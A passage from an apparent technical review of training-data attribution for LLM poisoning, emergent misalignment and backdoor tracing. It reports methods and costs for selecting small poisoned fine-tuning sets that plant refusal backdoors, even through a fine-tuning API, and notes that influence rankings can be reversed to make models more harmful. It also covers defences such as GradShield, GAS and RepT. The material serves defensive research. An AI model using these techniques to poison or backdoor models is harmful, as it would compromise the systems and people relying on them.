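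More accurate scores would fix only part of the problem, because the effects of training examples don't simply add up. Let zᵢ be 1 if example i is in the set and 0 if it isn't. Muhamed and colleagues write the success of a set as

**R = c + Σ aᵢzᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ + …**

The constant c is the success rate with no poisoned examples, aᵢ is the effect of example i alone, and bᵢⱼ is the extra effect of having i and j together. Further terms cover larger groups. A ranking based on single-example scores uses only the aᵢ.

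If b is negative, the two examples are redundant. For instance, if either of two documents is enough to teach a model a fact, then R = z₁ + z₂ − z₁z₂, and including both gives R = 1 even though their separate effects add up to 2. If b is positive, the examples are complementary. When a question can be answered only by combining facts from two documents, R = z₁z₂. Neither document has any effect alone, so a ranking by individual effect would put both at the bottom, even though including both raises R from 0 to 1.

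Redundancy arises even in the earlier three-point regression, where θ was 1.5 and the total curvature was 6. Adding the point (1,5) raises θ by 0.5. Adding four copies raises θ by 1.4, not 2, because each copy also adds curvature, which reduces the effect of the others. Deletion has the opposite effect. In *Finding Most Influential Sets*, Konrad and Kuschnig (2026) derive an exact formula for least squares that adds up the pulls of the deleted points and divides the total by the curvature of the remaining points. Deleting more points shrinks the divisor, so the effect grows faster than the sum of the pulls. They also show a five-point dataset in which the point with the largest individual effect isn't in the most influential set of three.

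Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Most Influential Subset Selection* that picking the top-ranked examples can miss the most influential set, even in linear regression and even if the user knows each example's exact effect. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* that better methods for scoring single examples, such as MAGIC, can't solve this problem if the user just adds up the scores. On a reasoning task they designed to have strong interactions, a model that allowed for joint effects predicted training results with 89% less error than an additive one. The gain was much smaller in ordinary fine-tuning on facts, where the share of variation explained rose from 58% to 67%, so additive scores may describe typical datasets reasonably well.

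But an attacker wants an unusually effective set, not a typical one. In the refusal task, Muhamed and colleagues built a set by repeatedly adding whichever example helped most. Its success rate was 0% with two examples, 33% with three and 76% with four. Four copies of the best single example never succeeded, although adding up separate effects would rank them above any other four examples. This is stronger evidence that the examples interact than the rise in success rate, since the model might change its answer only once the total effect is large enough. The four examples that worked best alone reached 49%, so even a perfect ranking of single examples would have left the attacker 27 points short here.

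Searching a larger pool for high scores can make an attack less successful. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) found that summed scores correlated with the actual effects of groups of examples, but *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) notes that the predicted size of those effects can still be far off. An attacker could tolerate these errors if the top of the ranking were right, but overestimated examples collect there. When Muhamed and colleagues enlarged the candidate pool for SmolLM from 900 to 50,000, the TRAK scores of the chosen sets rose while their success rate fell from 36% to 16%. The learned search improved from 60% to 68% on the same pools because it tests its predictions and learns from the results.

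Attribution users can correct for some of this. Penalising candidates that resemble those already chosen raised TRAK's best result in the larger experiment to 76% on refusal, close to the learned search's 80%. On the command task, it reached only 49%, compared with 69% for the learned search. Both TRAK figures are the best from a range of penalty settings and pool sizes, and finding the right settings takes extra trial runs.

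*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) builds the correction into the influence formula by adding a term for each pair of examples. Heo and colleagues used the new formula to choose 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B. The fine-tuned model averaged 66.9 across seven tests, compared with 63.0 when the examples were chosen at random and 57.3 when they were chosen by ordinary influence functions. Heo and colleagues did not test poisoning, but a method that finds useful sets of training data could presumably find harmful ones too. Muhamed and colleagues' comparison doesn't include this method or MAGIC, so it may understate how much the best current attribution methods could help an attacker.

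### An attack without gradients

Most attribution methods need gradients, so a developer might hope to prevent these attacks by keeping the model's weights private and offering fine-tuning only through an API. Muhamed and colleagues tested this defense on Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model. Its weights are public, but the researchers used only a fine-tuning API, submitting training data and querying the resulting models without using the weights or gradients.

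The attacker added two poisoned examples to 200 clean ones, again with refusal as the backdoor behavior. Random pairs succeeded 16% of the time on average, and the best of 200 random pairs reached 46%. The learned search reached 72% with the same number of trial runs, though its results varied by about seven percentage points between repeated runs. The search needs only the text of the poisoned examples and a measure of how well each trial worked.

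Withholding gradients would therefore block direct attribution on a model but leave the stronger attack available. It may not do much to stop attribution-based attacks either, since an attacker could compute the scores on another model. Muhamed and colleagues computed TRAK scores on ten models and tested the poison set selected with each model's scores on all the others. For every target, a set selected with some other model's scores was more effective than the one selected with the target's own. An attacker wouldn't know in advance which proxy to use, but access to the victim's own gradients doesn't seem to be much of an advantage.

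The API gives the provider some control, because a search like this one takes hundreds of similar fine-tuning jobs, which the provider can see and could limit. If an attacker works on downloaded weights instead, nobody else can count the trial runs.

### Costs and limits

A full learned search on one of the small Llama tasks took about 76 hours on one high-end GPU, which Muhamed and colleagues price at $75 to $150. At the same rate, the low-budget attacker's ten trial runs would cost about a dollar. In the larger experiment, each run took about 40 minutes, so 1,500 runs would cost $1,000 to $2,000. The researchers avoided most of that expense by training the search on small runs and testing only its top ten choices at full size. Those ten choices averaged 69%, compared with 52% for random choice with the same total computing time.

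These costs are for an attacker who can imitate the victim's training and so experiment beforehand. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley et al., 2025) observes that many papers on data poisoning assume the attacker can do this. Muhamed and colleagues tested sets chosen for Llama-3-8B on nine other models, and the best of ten chosen sets beat the best of ten random sets in only 16 of 27 comparisons. An attacker who guesses the wrong model could lose much of the benefit of the search.

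The researchers also chose conditions in which selection matters, using the smallest number of poisoned examples that had a noticeable effect. An attacker who can add many more may not need to choose them carefully. Every poisoned example in a task has the same reply, which a simple check for repeated text might catch, whereas Infusion's image edits are hard to see. The attacks have not been tested against active defences, and all the experiments involve fine-tuning, not pretraining. Muhamed and colleagues released their code but not the finished poison sets.

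Diluting the poisoned data with clean data did not reliably protect against the attack. Doubling the clean data eliminated the attack when each training step used the whole dataset, but with the small batches that developers normally use, the attack still reached 71% in some runs. Extra clean data can even help the attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that poisoned data with little effect alone created a hidden backdoor after they added similar clean data without the trigger.

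Attribution is therefore most useful to an attacker who can afford only a few trials, and even then it adds about four points in the fairest comparison. For small fine-tuning jobs, restricting the tools would not stop anyone who could spend $150 on trial runs instead. That could change for the largest models, where each trial costs far more, and especially for pretraining, where an attacker may not be able to afford even one. Influence scores from a small proxy might be most useful in those cases, but they would have to carry over to a much larger model.

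## Emergent misalignment: one ranking that can reduce or increase harm

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful data, such as code with security holes or wrong medical advice, gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Harmless versions of the same datasets don't have a comparable effect. One proposed explanation is that models learn something like a villainous character early in training, and that the narrow data strengthens it.

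In emergent misalignment, the whole dataset may be bad, whereas the attacker in the poisoning experiments chose a handful of examples to add to clean data. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues at EleutherAI (2026) asked whether some bad examples do more damage than others. They computed attribution scores with EleutherAI's Bergson library.

### From a judge's grade to an influence score

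Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, separately on three datasets of wrong or unsafe advice about cars, careers and education, each with 5,900 examples. They then asked the model 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or how to put out burning oil, and collected ten answers to each. A second language model graded every answer from 0 (totally misaligned) to 9 (totally aligned), and grades below 3 counted as misaligned. The original model gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time. After fine-tuning on the career dataset, about 45% of its answers were misaligned.

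An influence function needs a behaviour f that has a gradient. The judge's grade doesn't have one, because the judge reads finished text and never touches the model's parameters. The researchers got round this with a technique from reinforcement learning, which works with the probability of each answer instead. In simplified form, with the sign set so that f measures misalignment,

**∇f = Σ (average grade for the question − grade of the answer) · ∇log p(answer)**

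where the sum runs over all 440 answers and p is the probability that the model gives to an answer. Suppose a question has two answers with grades of 2 and 8. The average is 5, so the bad answer gets a weight of +3 and the good one −3, and moving the parameters along ∇f makes the bad answer more likely and the good one less likely. Whatever the two answers share, such as being in English or offering advice, largely cancels out, so examples gain less from a merely similar format.

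The rest is the ordinary influence formula with the EK-FAC approximation. Paulo and colleagues also tried plain gradient similarity, which was much faster and almost as good.

### Using both ends of the ranking

To test the scores, they removed a fifth of the career advice, retrained the model and measured misalignment again. They ran each condition 12 times, combining four random starting points with three orders of the data. For comparison, they ranked the examples with WildGuard, a classifier that estimates how likely a request or reply is to be harmful.

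| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | about 45% |
| Most influential (EK-FAC) | about 40% |
| Least influential (EK-FAC) | almost 55% |
| Most harmful (WildGuard) | no significant change |
| Least harmful (WildGuard) | about 47% |

A developer can delete the top of the EK-FAC ranking to make a model slightly safer, but anyone can delete the bottom to make it more harmful. Deleting the bottom has about twice the effect, probably because every example in the dataset is bad. Deleting the worst fifth leaves 4,720 examples that still cause misalignment, while deleting the mildest fifth leaves a dataset with a higher proportion of the worst examples.

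Differences between selections are larger when the model trains on very little data. With 295 examples (5% of the dataset), misalignment was as high as 60% with one selection and 20% with another. But a random 5% already produced slightly more misalignment than the full dataset, so someone who wants a harmful model gains far less than 40 percentage points from selecting examples.

Training on 1% of the data had little effect, but this may be due more to the training setup than to the examples. At 16 examples per update, 59 examples give only four updates, and the learning rate was still rising from zero. When Paulo and colleagues repeated the examples to keep the number of updates constant, the top 1% produced most of the misalignment that the full dataset did, and the bottom 1% produced hardly any.

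The middle of the ranking is also informative. The dataset was split into tenths by score, and a separate model was trained on each. Misalignment rose with influence, though not at every step, from about 20 points below that of a model trained on a random tenth to about 20 points above it. The scores and the test used the same questions, which could have made the method look better than it is, but scores computed from half of the questions worked just as well on the full set.

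The ranking partly captures how well an example teaches the narrow task. A model trained on the least influential fifth of the data gave bad career advice just under 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for a model trained on the full dataset. Beyond that, nobody knows what makes an example influential. Many of the top-ranked replies that Paulo and colleagues print are absurd or dismiss all training and qualifications, while several of the bottom-ranked replies are merely unhelpful, such as one that recommends a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years' experience. When they had a language model grade the examples for wrongness, overconfidence and three other qualities, the grades correlated only moderately with influence, and selecting data by grade changed the model less than selecting it by influence did.

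### Attribution against a harm classifier

WildGuard correctly called all the bad advice unsafe, so it had little basis for ranking one piece above another. Paulo and colleagues therefore repeated the test on an equal mix of good and bad advice, which should suit a classifier better. They measured how well each method separated the two by AUC, the probability that a random bad example scores higher than a random good one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). WildGuard scored 0.9998 and EK-FAC 0.917. Yet when they removed the top-scored fifth of the examples and retrained, the model was slightly less misaligned if EK-FAC had chosen the examples to remove than if WildGuard had.

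Both results can be true because AUC ignores how the bad examples are ranked against each other. Suppose a dataset has five good examples, which have no effect, and five bad ones, which add 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points of misalignment. A classifier that separates good from bad perfectly, but gives all the bad ones the same score, has an AUC of 1. Removing two of the examples it flags eliminates 6 points on average. An attribution method that orders the bad examples correctly, but ranks the weakest below two of the good ones, has an AUC of 23/25, or 0.92. Removing its top two examples eliminates 9 points.

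The attribution method loses its advantage when enough examples can be removed to cover all the bad ones. With five removals, the classifier eliminates all 15 points and the attribution method 14. In the real experiment, half of the data was bad and the researchers removed only a fifth, so most of the bad examples remained and it mattered which ones were removed.

Rosser and Lee tested the larger budget in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations and removed half of the total.

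| How they chose the 6,000 to remove | Bad examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0 | 18.7% |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Shift in activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0% |

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. The judge only read each document, and its selections eliminated the misalignment. EK-FAC beat random removal by only 1.8 points, which could be chance with 800 graded answers per model. The budget explains the judge's success but not EK-FAC's poor result. The activation method removed fewer bad examples than EK-FAC and still halved the misalignment, so EK-FAC seems to have missed some of the most damaging ones.

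If a developer can delete everything that looks bad, a good content classifier is the better tool. Attribution is more useful when all the data looks equally bad or when the developer can delete only a small amount of it.

Neither approach works on every behaviour. Rosser and Lee also tried to remove seven ordinary habits that a model showed after general fine-tuning, such as using bold text or telling users that their feelings are valid. With either method, removing the top-scored 10% or 25% of documents generally reduced these habits no more than removing random documents did. The clear exception was refusal of harmful requests. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained anything like the phrase about feelings, yet removing 10% didn't make the model use it less. Training on coding problems alone also brought out these habits, though some of them more weakly. Rosser and Lee suspect that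 almost any fine-tuning of this kind switches the model into an assistant character that it had already learned, in which case no small set of documents is responsible. If so, an attacker would have as much trouble producing these habits by selecting influential documents as a developer would have removing them by deleting those documents.

### Scores from another model

Paulo and colleagues tested ten more Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, to see how well a proxy's scores carry over. All ten became misaligned when trained on the bad advice. For each model, removing the most influential fifth of its training data left less misalignment than removing the least influential fifth.

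Which examples those were varied much more from model to model. On the car advice, most pairs of models had rank correlations between 0.3 and 0.6. On the other two datasets, some correlations were negative. Rankings from two runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, so random variation explains only a small part of the difference between models.

Scores from Qwen or Llama also worked for filtering OLMo's data, but the gap between removing the top fifth and removing the bottom fifth was generally smaller than with OLMo's own scores. The same was true when the researchers used other models' scores to filter the data for Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Choosing a proxy from the same family wasn't reliably better, since the best proxy sometimes came from another family.

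This seems to contradict Muhamed and colleagues, whose best proxy always beat the target model's own scores. But they chose that proxy from nine after seeing the results. They were also picking a few examples to add, and one lucky choice matters more there than when removing 1,180. Both studies suggest that a proxy's scores are usable but unpredictable.

A wrong proxy can reverse the ranking. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas et al., 2026) scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code samples by how closely their gradients matched those of harmful answers from misaligned models. With gradients from a misaligned Mistral model, the AUC was 0.865 for Mistral's own harmful answers and 0.832 for Qwen's. With gradients from a misaligned Qwen model, it was 0.604 for Qwen's own answers and 0.247 for Mistral's. An AUC of 0.247, well below 0.5, means that secure code usually scored higher than insecure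 code, so a developer who deleted the highest-scoring samples would have removed mostly secure code.

The signal was also weak or absent in the same two models before the insecure-code training, with AUCs of 0.431 for Mistral and 0.552 for Qwen. For this behaviour, a developer may have to train the misaligned model before they can use the scores to find what caused the misalignment.

### Concept Influence

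Ordinary influence functions start from a particular answer, and the wording of that answer can distort the ranking. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) describes a fine-tuned model that gave a violent reply to a question about revenge. The reply also mentioned identity checks and privacy, and ordinary influence functions traced it to training text about legal terms, tax relief and food.

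Their method, developed mainly at the research nonprofit FAR.AI, replaces the answer with a concept. It relies on the finding that some traits correspond to a direction v in a layer's activations, so that a model's activations point further along v when it shows the trait. The behaviour becomes

**f(θ) = v · a(x, θ)**

where a(x, θ) is the list of activations for the input x. The rest of the influence formula stays the same. With a direction for "evil", the revenge reply led to training text about conspiracy theories, crime and historical oppression.

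Kowal and colleagues tested the scores by removing examples and retraining models on the rest. They used four datasets in which half of the examples were bad: extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or wrong arithmetic. A language model rated how evil the retrained models were from 0 to 100. Removing the top-scored examples made the models less evil, and removing the lowest-scored ones made them more evil. Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets.

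Here too, the attribution scores were effective at identifying data that makes a model worse. *Concept Influence* reports that Qwen2.5-7B had an evil score of about 1 after training on the full insecure-code dataset and about 10 after training only on the highest-scored examples. Gonçalo Paulo and Louis Jaburi worked on both this study and the EleutherAI one, so the two studies don't independently confirm each other.

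The time savings come from two shortcuts, Projection Difference and Vector Filter. Concept Influence itself took 1,170 seconds to score 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 for ordinary influence functions. Neither figure includes computing the curvature. If we ignore curvature and some of the model's internal structure, the formula reduces to how far training on an example would push the activations along v. Projection Difference estimates this push by subtracting the activations for the model's own reply from those for the training reply. It took 142 seconds, most of it spent generating the model's replies. Vector Filter skips those replies and measures only how far the training example's activations point along v. It took 57 seconds, about a twentieth of the time Concept Influence took.

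The shortcuts can fail when the training data is very different from the behaviour. Vector Filter sometimes missed the harmful examples completely when they were arithmetic mistakes. But it did best on OpenAssistant, a real dataset of conversations written by volunteers. Fine-tuning on all of the English data raised a model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that Vector Filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil score of 0.8.

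Both shortcuts work on the original model, so a developer can screen a dataset before training on it. Anyone else with an open-weight model and a direction for the trait can screen the dataset the same way and keep the examples the developer would remove.

### GradShield and data that looks harmless

*What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) used similar scores to find harmless-looking fine-tuning examples that weaken a model's safety training. A filter for harmful content has little to detect in these examples. *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a gradient-based defense against them for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data.

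GradShield needs a measure of safety that has a gradient. When a safety-trained model gets a harmful request, its reply usually starts with "I", as in "I cannot help", and after harmful fine-tuning it usually starts with "Sure". The safety measure S is the model's score for "I" minus its score for "Sure" as the first word. Each training example z then gets the score

**score(z) = ∇L(z, θ₀) · ∇S(θ₀)**

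where θ₀ stands for the parameters before fine-tuning. (The full version first adjusts the loss gradient as the optimizer would.) Training moves the parameters against the loss gradient, so a positive score means that training on z should lower S.

The researchers prove that a score of this kind approximates leave-one-out retraining when the learning rate is small, though the error grows with the number of training steps. The proof uses a score averaged over the whole training run and many harmful requests, whereas the practical version uses only the starting model and one request. Some evidence supports using one request, as scores from a single request had a correlation of 0.92 with the average over nine others.

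The company first fine-tunes on all the customer's data and runs a safety test. Only if the model fails does GradShield look for a group of examples with unusually high scores and remove them, after which the company retrains and tests again. The company can repeat this with a stricter or looser cut-off, and it rejects the job if no version is both safe and useful.

The main experiments added 100 harmful examples to 1,000 useful ones. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B model did not refuse.

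| Defence | Openly harmful examples | Harmless-looking examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 75% |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 75% | 29% |
| Llama Guard (content classifier) | 7% | 53% |
| Adding safety examples | 93% | 8% |
| GradShield | 1% | 1% |

On a third, milder harmful dataset, GradShield reduced the rate from 16% to 6%, but adding safety examples reduced it to zero. GradShield is still the only defence in the table that worked well on both kinds of data.

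Scoring takes about as long as one pass of training, which adds 25% to a typical four-pass job. This excludes retraining, which at least doubles the time for any job that fails the first test. The method also works less well when most of the data is harmful. With 90% harmful data, the model still complied with a quarter of harmful requests after two rounds of filtering. If the starting model is already compromised, its gradients no longer separate good data from bad.

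Backdoors are a bigger gap, and Hu, Huang and colleagues exclude them. A model with a backdoor would pass the first safety test, so the filter would never run. Finding deliberately planted examples is a separate problem.

Reddy and colleagues ran a larger test of gradient filtering on ordinary data. They scored all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset, by their similarity to unsafe replies, which took about an hour on eight high-end GPUs. They then removed the top fifth, trained models on the rest, and attacked those models with a standard automated jailbreak. For Llama 3.2 1B, the attack's success rate fell from 38% to 30%, while removing the fifth that a language-model judge rated least safe left it at 39%. This comparison slightly understates how well the judge can work, since removing only a tenth of the data by its ratings gave its best result, 35%. The gradients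 came from a small Qwen model, yet the filtered data also made Llama and OLMo models safer, so scores for general safety may carry over between model families better than scores for emergent misalignment.

Gradient filtering can't catch everything, because some of the damage doesn't depend on which examples the model sees. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports fine-tuning models on 100 harmless examples chosen because their gradients conflicted least with safety. These examples did less damage than random ones, but the models still complied with more than 52% of harmful requests. A company that relied on the gradient scores alone would have approved that data. GradShield's safety test after training might still detect the damage, but could then only reject the job.

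## Tracing poisoned data after an attack

A backdoor has no visible effect until its trigger appears, so a developer may learn of it only when the finished model misbehaves, for example by reading a stop sign as a speed limit sign. An auditor then has to trace that one failure back to the training examples that caused it and undo their effect.

The auditor starts with an input the model got wrong and scores every training example for its influence on the wrong answer. They remove the highest-scoring examples, retrain the model on the rest and try the input again. If the model still gets it wrong, they compute new scores and remove more examples. They also need to test other inputs, because the attack may still work on them and because removing too much clean data makes the whole model worse.

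### Why planted examples are hard to find

Attackers usually plant few examples, so even a good detector can raise more false alarms than true ones. Suppose 70 of 10,070 training examples are unsafe. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 63 of the unsafe examples and 100 of the 10,000 harmless ones. Only 63 of the 163 flagged examples are unsafe, a precision of 39%. With the same 70 examples among ten million harmless ones, the detector would raise 100,000 false alarms, and its precision would be 0.06%.

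AUC, the measure used above for insecure code and bad advice, doesn't show this problem because it doesn't depend on how rare the bad examples are. Many researchers instead report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is roughly the average precision as the auditor works down the ranking. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of bad examples in the data, which is 0.007 when 70 of the 10,070 examples are bad.

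The precision the auditor needs depends on their goal. Deleting 100 harmless examples out of 10,000 to repair a model does very little harm. But a precision of 39% is far too low to justify accusing whoever supplied a particular document.

### Rescaling the gradients

An early experiment showed that influence scores can fail badly at this task. In *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) trained networks to tell frogs from airplanes using 10,000 photographs, plus 150 handwritten zeros labelled as airplanes. Networks trained without the zeros classified new zeros almost at random, while those trained with them always classified new zeros as airplanes. The 150 images were clearly responsible, yet influence functions identified them with an area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) of only 0.029, compared with about 0.015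 for a random ranking.

The network learns the planted examples so well that their gradients, and therefore their attribution scores, almost vanish. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this a low-loss penalty. The same happens in the language models that Yu and colleagues later studied.

The remedy is to divide each gradient by its length, so that only its direction affects the score. Suppose the failed input's gradient has length 1. A planted example's gradient points in exactly the same direction but has length 0.01, so the example scores 0.01. A clean example's gradient has length 5 and a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with the failed input's gradient, so it scores 0.5. After rescaling, the planted example scores 1 and the clean one 0.1.

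Their main method, GAS, adds up these similarities over checkpoints saved during training:

**score(z) = Σ ηₜ · cos(∇L(z, θₜ), ∇L(z_test, θₜ))**

Here z_test is the failed input paired with the model's wrong answer, and θₜ and ηₜ are the parameters and learning rate at checkpoint t. The formula omits a constant. GAS reached an AUPRC of 0.977 on the handwritten zeros. Influence functions rose only to 0.215 with rescaling but no checkpoints, and TracIn, an older method that uses checkpoints without rescaling, reached 0.309. GAS needs both, probably because the early checkpoints record the period when the network was still learning the planted images.

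To decide how many examples to remove, Hammoudeh and Lowd measure how far each score lies above the median, relative to the usual spread of the scores. They remove the examples above a cut-off, retrain, and repeat until the model no longer makes the mistake. The table shows the results for four published attacks.

| Attack | Planted examples removed | Clean examples removed | Original attack success | Change in accuracy (points) |
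|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | 98.4% | 0.07% | 99.8% | 0.0 |
| Image backdoor | 87.6% | 0.50% | 90.5% | −0.1 |
| Text poisoning | 99.6% | 0.02% | 97.9% | +0.2 |
| Image poisoning | 65.1% | 0.02% | 77.9% | 0.0 |

The procedure runs until the attack fails on the input under investigation, so a better test is how often the attack still succeeds on other inputs with the same trigger. On those inputs, the success rate fell from 100% to 4.7% for the speech backdoor and from 90.5% to 11.9% for the image backdoor.

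False alarms were much rarer in the text result than in the case of the 70 unsafe examples. The attacker had planted 50 examples among 67,349 clean ones, and the method removed nearly all of the planted examples and only about 13 clean ones, so its precision was around 80%.

The scores can also help find an attack's target before anyone reports a failure. An attacker who plants only a few examples needs each to have an unusually strong effect on the target, so an input is suspicious if a few training examples have extreme scores for it. Searching for such inputs gave an AUPRC above 0.8 on all four attacks.

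### Watching the scores change

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, start from one failed test image and compute its EK-FAC scores. They then give the image a random label, alter it with a standard transformation such as blurring or rotation, and compute the scores again. For training example zᵢ and transformation gⱼ, the change is

**Δᵢⱼ = I(zᵢ, gⱼ(x)) − I(zᵢ, x)**

where x is the failed image with the model's wrong label, and I is the influence score, with its sign set so that a high score means the example supports the prediction. The changes break the link between the trigger and the attacker's label, so the scores of planted examples drop under nearly every transformation. The scores of clean examples move less and in no consistent direction. The method flags an example if its score falls by more than a set amount under all, or all but a few, of the transformations.

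Li and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs, after poisoning 0.25% to 1% of the training images. The patch attack adds a small square to an image and changes its label. The frequency attack also changes the label but spreads a faint pattern over the whole image. The clean-label attack makes changes that are hard to see and keeps the labels correct. Each cell in the table gives the share of poisoned images the method found, followed by its precision.

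| Attack | TRAK | EK-FAC | Δ-Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | 94% / 1.9% | 67% / 2.8% | 99% / 17.6% |
| CIFAR-10, frequency | 71% / 1.4% | 100% / 2.9% | 100% / 13.3% |
| CIFAR-10, clean-label | 50% / 1.0% | 17% / 0.8% | 19% / 3.3% |
| CIFAR-100, patch | 100% / 1.4% | 70% / 3.2% | 97% / 37.3% |
| CIFAR-100, frequency | 97% / 0.5% | 97% / 0.9% | 100% / 2.9% |
| CIFAR-100, clean-label | 48% / 0.2% | 47% / 0.4% | 62% / 2.1% |

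TRAK and EK-FAC often find planted images only by flagging large numbers of clean ones. EK-FAC found all 500 planted images in the CIFAR-10 frequency attack, but its precision was 2.9%, so it must have flagged about 17,000 of the 50,000 training images. TRAK did no better than chance on the CIFAR-10 clean-label attack, since it found half of the planted images by flagging about half of the dataset. Retraining without the flagged images reduced the attack's success rate below 5% in all six cases for Δ-Influence and in three for EK-FAC.

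The low-loss penalty may explain part of the failure, since neither method rescales the gradients. Another likely cause is that a single score mixes a training image's link to the attack with everything else it shares with the test image. Results for the CIFAR-10 patch attack support this. When Li and colleagues changed only the label between the two sets of scores, they found 98% of the planted images, up from 67% with EK-FAC, but precision was still only 4%. When they changed only the image, they found 69% of the planted images and precision rose to 14%.

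An auditor can sometimes stop an attack without finding most of the planted data. In the CIFAR-10 clean-label attack, Δ-Influence found only 19% of it, yet retraining without the flagged images stopped the attack completely. Removing the other 81% instead left the attack working every time. The comparison is slightly uneven because the flagged images included nearly 3,000 clean ones, some of which may have helped the attack. To stop a frequency attack, the auditor has to remove nearly all of the planted images.

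The results also depend on which images the auditor starts from. When Li and colleagues started from a known planted image in the CIFAR-10 clean-label attack instead of the failed test image, the method found only 8% of the planted data and the attack still worked. Starting from several failed images helps. In a patch attack on a set of larger photographs, precision rose from 49% with one failed image to 67% with five.

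These are small image classifiers. Li and colleagues tuned the cut-offs on validation data to balance detections against false alarms, but someone facing an unknown attack may have no labelled examples to tune on.

### Reading the model's activations

Representation gradient tracing (RepT) avoids the model's billions of parameters and compares activations instead. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, describe each training example, and the failed exchange, by a signature with two parts:

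**h(z) = [a(z), ∇ₐL(z)]**

The first part of each signature, a(z), is the activations at the last token (a word or part of a word) of the prompt, which summarise how the model has processed the request. The second is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at the first token of the reply, which shows how those activations would have to change to make that reply more likely. Both parts come from the same layer, usually the last or the one whose activations differ most from those of the layer before it. The influence score is the cosine similarity between two signatures.

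The researchers fine-tuned three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples, 250 of them planted, and compared RepT with six other methods, including influence functions and TracIn. When the planted examples created a backdoor, they made up at least 99.9% of RepT's top 100 examples on average. No other method reached 10%, and random choice would give 5%. When the planted examples were openly harmful instead, RepT's precision was at least 98%. The next best method, LESS, compares gradients after adjusting them as the optimizer would, and its precision was between 43% and 56%.

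RepT is also faster than influence functions, taking 22 minutes instead of 20 hours on a 7-billion-parameter model. On a 70-billion-parameter model it took five hours, and 98.5% of its top 100 examples were harmful. Both models were fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed.

But the backdoor test was easy for a similarity method, because every planted prompt began with the same trigger and the ordinary prompts did not. The main experiments also only rank the examples, and do not test removing them and retraining.

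### When clean examples look like planted ones

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when safe examples resemble the unsafe ones. The researchers hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. They then repeated the test with safe look-alikes, such as refusals of harmful requests, among the ordinary data. The table gives the AUPRC, averaged over three sources of unsafe data.

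| Method | Without look-alikes | With look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Similar activations (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| EK-FAC (Llama 3.2 1B) | 0.609 | 0.334 |
| WildGuard (content classifier) | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard (content classifier) | 0.782 | 0.766 |

Comparing activations alone, which is roughly the first half of RepT, was nearly perfect until look-alike refusals were added. The attribution methods then wrongly identified many of these refusals as unsafe examples, since both answer the same kind of request. All of them still did far better than a random ranking, which would score below 0.01. Removing the 30 examples that LESS ranked highest and retraining also made the model safer.

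The change barely affected the content classifiers, so they are the better choice for openly unsafe text. They were also the better choice for filtering harmful advice when the developer could delete a lot of it. They would have less evidence to use when planted examples look harmless.

*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the researchers behind RepT, tested a harder version of the problem. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on science questions so that a trigger produced a wrong answer, but only in certain contexts. Clean examples contained the same trigger in other contexts, with correct answers. Comparing activations flagged 21% of these harmless examples, twice as many as random choice would. TRAK's AUPRC was between 0.09 and 0.19, depending on the behaviour it scored, compared with 0.105 for a random ranking. The study did not test RepT itself.

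TracIn's performance depended heavily on the choice of behaviour. Its AUPRC was 0.48 when the behaviour was the loss on the whole reply, and 0.87 when it was the model's score for the wrong answer alone. A long reply contains many words unrelated to the attack, and averaging over them weakens the signal. With the wrong-answer score, TracIn flagged only 0.1% of the harmless trigger examples. Removing the top tenth of its ranking and retraining reduced the attack's success rate from 80.9% to about 5%, with little change in ordinary accuracy.

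No single choice worked for everything. Scoring the answer was good at finding examples with wrong answers but poor at finding those with mismatched explanations. An auditor should therefore describe the failure as narrowly as possible, and try another description if removing the examples found with the first doesn't fix the failure.

### What the auditor needs

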